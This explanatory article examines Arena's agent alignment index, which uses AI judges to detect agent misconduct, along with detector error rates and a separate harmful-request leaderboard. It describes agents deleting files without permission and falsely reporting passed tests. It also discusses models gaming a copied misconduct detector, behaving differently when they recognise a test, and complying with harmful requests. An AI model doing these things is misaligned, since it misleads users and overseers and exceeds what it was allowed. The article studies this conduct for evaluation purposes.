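These sessions give a model more opportunities to misbehave than a typical chat. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 agent tasks, of which 17.5% were code writing and 10.8% research. About three quarters of sessions used at least one tool, and 41% ran commands on a computer, where a model could, for example, delete the wrong folder.

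Reviewers check for each failure differently. To find an unauthorised action, a reviewer has to compare what the model did with what the user allowed. This often takes judgment, because someone who asks for a tidy folder has probably agreed to some deletions but not all. False attribution means crediting a statement or fact to the wrong source, so the reviewer has to check the source. Deceptive completion means falsely claiming to have finished the work. Reviewers can settle many of these cases from the session record, such as when a model reports that all tests passed but the record contains no test run.

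Checking 90,000 sessions this way requires software. On a neighbouring agent board, Arena uses an AI judge to decide which commands failed. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes one way to detect misbehaviour with an AI judge. The judge follows a written procedure for each session and records whether a given misbehaviour occurred, whether the decision was a close call and whether the case was severe. Severe cases include blatant, persistent misconduct and destructive actions that are hard to reverse. The researchers refined the procedure with particular care to avoid false alarms.

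False alarms matter because serious misbehaviour is fairly rare. If a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of sessions, and the detector catches a share $s$ of those cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the flagged share is

$$f+r(s-f).$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a detector catches 80% of sessions with misbehavior and wrongly flags 3% of sessions without it. A model that misbehaves in 1% of sessions would have a flagged rate of 3.8%, and one that misbehaves in 2% would have a rate of 4.5%. The second model misbehaves twice as often, but its flagged rate is only about a fifth higher, and about two thirds of its flags are false. If the detector's false-alarm rate were 2% for the second model, perhaps because that model came from the same provider as the judge, its flagged rate would fall to 3.6% and it would rank above the better-behaved model. A detector therefore needs to be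 checked separately on each provider's models.

NIST, the US standards institute, combines the scores of several AI judges to reduce the effect of one judge's occasional mistakes. In the example, requiring two independent judges to agree would raise the share of the second model's flags that are correct from 35% to about 94%, but it would also raise the share of real cases missed from 20% to 36%. The real improvement would be smaller because judges built on similar models tend to make the same mistakes. Even after checking reported cases of cheating by hand, NIST warned that its tool could have missed others.

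### The first results

Arena named OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.7 among the highest-scoring models and reported that alignment was improving from one generation to the next. It also found that leading models still deleted files without permission and reported checks they had not performed. IT之家 reported that several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, with Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth.

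Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) ranks the models differently. It scores coding sessions on task completion, users' praise and complaints, steerability and reliable use of the command line. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led with 1487 points, and GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) was 13th with 1241. The two lists are six weeks apart, and several models above Sol on the coding list are newer than the first Alignment Index, but the lists would still lead someone choosing a coding agent to different models.

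With 90,000 sessions spread evenly over 27 models, each model would have about 3,300. If 2% of a model's sessions contained a failure, the standard error of that figure would be about 0.24 percentage points. A rate of 3% would be clearly distinguishable from 2%, but a rate of 2.5% would not.

The index is much less informative about very rare failures. If a model did something disastrous in one session out of 10,000, there would be a 72% chance of finding no example in 3,300 sessions. Researchers need to collect such cases separately. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for overreach and deception, and 25 involved both. The catalogue covers only known incidents, so it can't be used to estimate any model's rate of such incidents.

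### Old distortions in a new form

The index avoids the main weakness of voting, because Arena can count a false claim even if the user doesn't notice it. A cheerful tone should also matter less, provided the detector ignores it. Because real users supply the tasks, a provider can't prepare for a fixed list of questions.

Real tasks are also harder for a model to recognise as a test. Arena gave this as a reason for its new work when it announced its funding in October 2026, arguing that fixed benchmarks fail once models notice that they are being tested (quoted in IT之家). But a model might still recognise Arena from its tools, standing instructions or file system, and behave more carefully there than when working for a customer. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory to look for sabotage of safety research, and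 also studied whether the models could tell the evaluation from real use. Arena could run a similar check by asking models to distinguish its sessions from those of other services.

Private testing could reintroduce selection bias. Suppose a provider tested 27 identical private variants in 3,300 agent sessions each and released the one with the fewest failures. If the true failure rate were 2%, the released variant would appear to fail about 1.5% of the time. New sessions would correct this, as new votes do on the text board.

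A provider could also build a copy of the misconduct detector and train a model to satisfy it. Arena's own research shows that automatic judges can work as training signals. In November 2026, Arena reported gaining 50 Arena points by training with a reward model based only on an AI agent's use of finished applications. Training with the copied detector might teach a model to be honest, or it might teach the model to write "the work should be ready" where it used to claim that all tests had passed. The vaguer wording would reduce the number of provable deceptions, but users would know less.

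An index of failures also favours models that do little. A model that asks permission before every step will take few unauthorised actions, and one that declines the task will take none. Readers therefore need to look at task completion as well as the index.

Capability affects the count in a less obvious way. Suppose one model completes 95% of its tasks and lies about 20% of its failures, while another completes 80% and lies about 10% of its failures. The first makes a false claim in 1% of tasks and the second in 2%. The first has the better record even though it is twice as likely to lie when it fails. For a user, the first model may still be the safer choice. But someone who wants to know how a model behaves under difficulty needs tests in which every model runs into the same obstacle, like the broken tools in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*

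No outside team appears to have published a check of the index. Outsiders could estimate the detector's errors only if Arena released labelled sessions, including some that the detector passed as clean. Such a check is more valuable because Arena also sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

### Harmful requests

On 3 December 2026 Arena published a separate agent safety leaderboard for the opposite problem, in which the user wants something the model should refuse. The 735 harmful requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on 15 open-weight models in an environment cut off from the internet, and another AI model scored the results.

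凤凰网科技 reported that the models complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. These differences are much larger than those at the top of the text board.

MiniMax's model complied with 44.2% of the requests in a single run, and with 68.3% at least once in five attempts. If each attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of success, the second figure would be about 95%. The model therefore seems to comply consistently with some kinds of request and refuse others, so repeating a request helps an attacker less than it would if the attempts were independent.

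Models that began by using a tool went on to comply in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before refusing, but a voter who read only the final message would have seen a proper refusal.

This test returns to a fixed set of requests, which models might learn to recognise. Arena calls it a preview and has not yet used it to test closed models, so the results can't show whether the leaders of the text board are any safer.

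### Does broad preference carry some information?

*EigenBench*, by Chang, Piff and colleagues, lists Arena among existing alignment benchmarks, although it proposes replacing human votes with a weighted average of models' judgments of one another. There is a reasonable case for including Arena, because doing what users want is a large part of alignment, and people generally dislike answers that ignore their instructions, lecture them or contain lies they can detect. A model with a very low score is probably failing its users in some of these ways.

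Visible good behaviour might also be a sign of good behaviour that voters can't see. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, robustness, acceptance of correction and scheming. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others. If models that are pleasant in chat also tended to do well in these categories, votes would provide some information about all of them. But the scenarios put models under pressure, with conflicting instructions and requests that escalated over several turns, whereas most Arena votes follow a single exchange. The GPT-4o update is a counterexample, since users who tried it liked the behaviour that OpenAI withdrew.

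Arena could test the argument by comparing the 27 models' text scores with their alignment scores. A positive correlation alone would not settle it, because newer models tend to be both more capable and better aligned. Suppose capability has a correlation of 0.7 with each of the two scores. Text scores and alignment scores would then have a correlation of about 0.49 with each other even if votes contained no separate information about alignment. If the observed correlation were 0.6, the part left after allowing for capability would be

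$$\frac{0.6-0.7\times0.7}{1-0.7^2}=0.22.$$

With 27 models, the standard error of such a figure is about 0.2, so it could easily be zero.

An experiment with voters would give a clearer answer. Arena could ask people to vote on two finished agent tasks, then show them what each model did along the way, including any files it deleted and any checks it claimed to make but didn't, and let them vote again. If few people changed their votes, the first vote would already reflect most of what they care about in the models' conduct. If many did, Arena could measure how many points models had gained because voters couldn't see each kind of failure.
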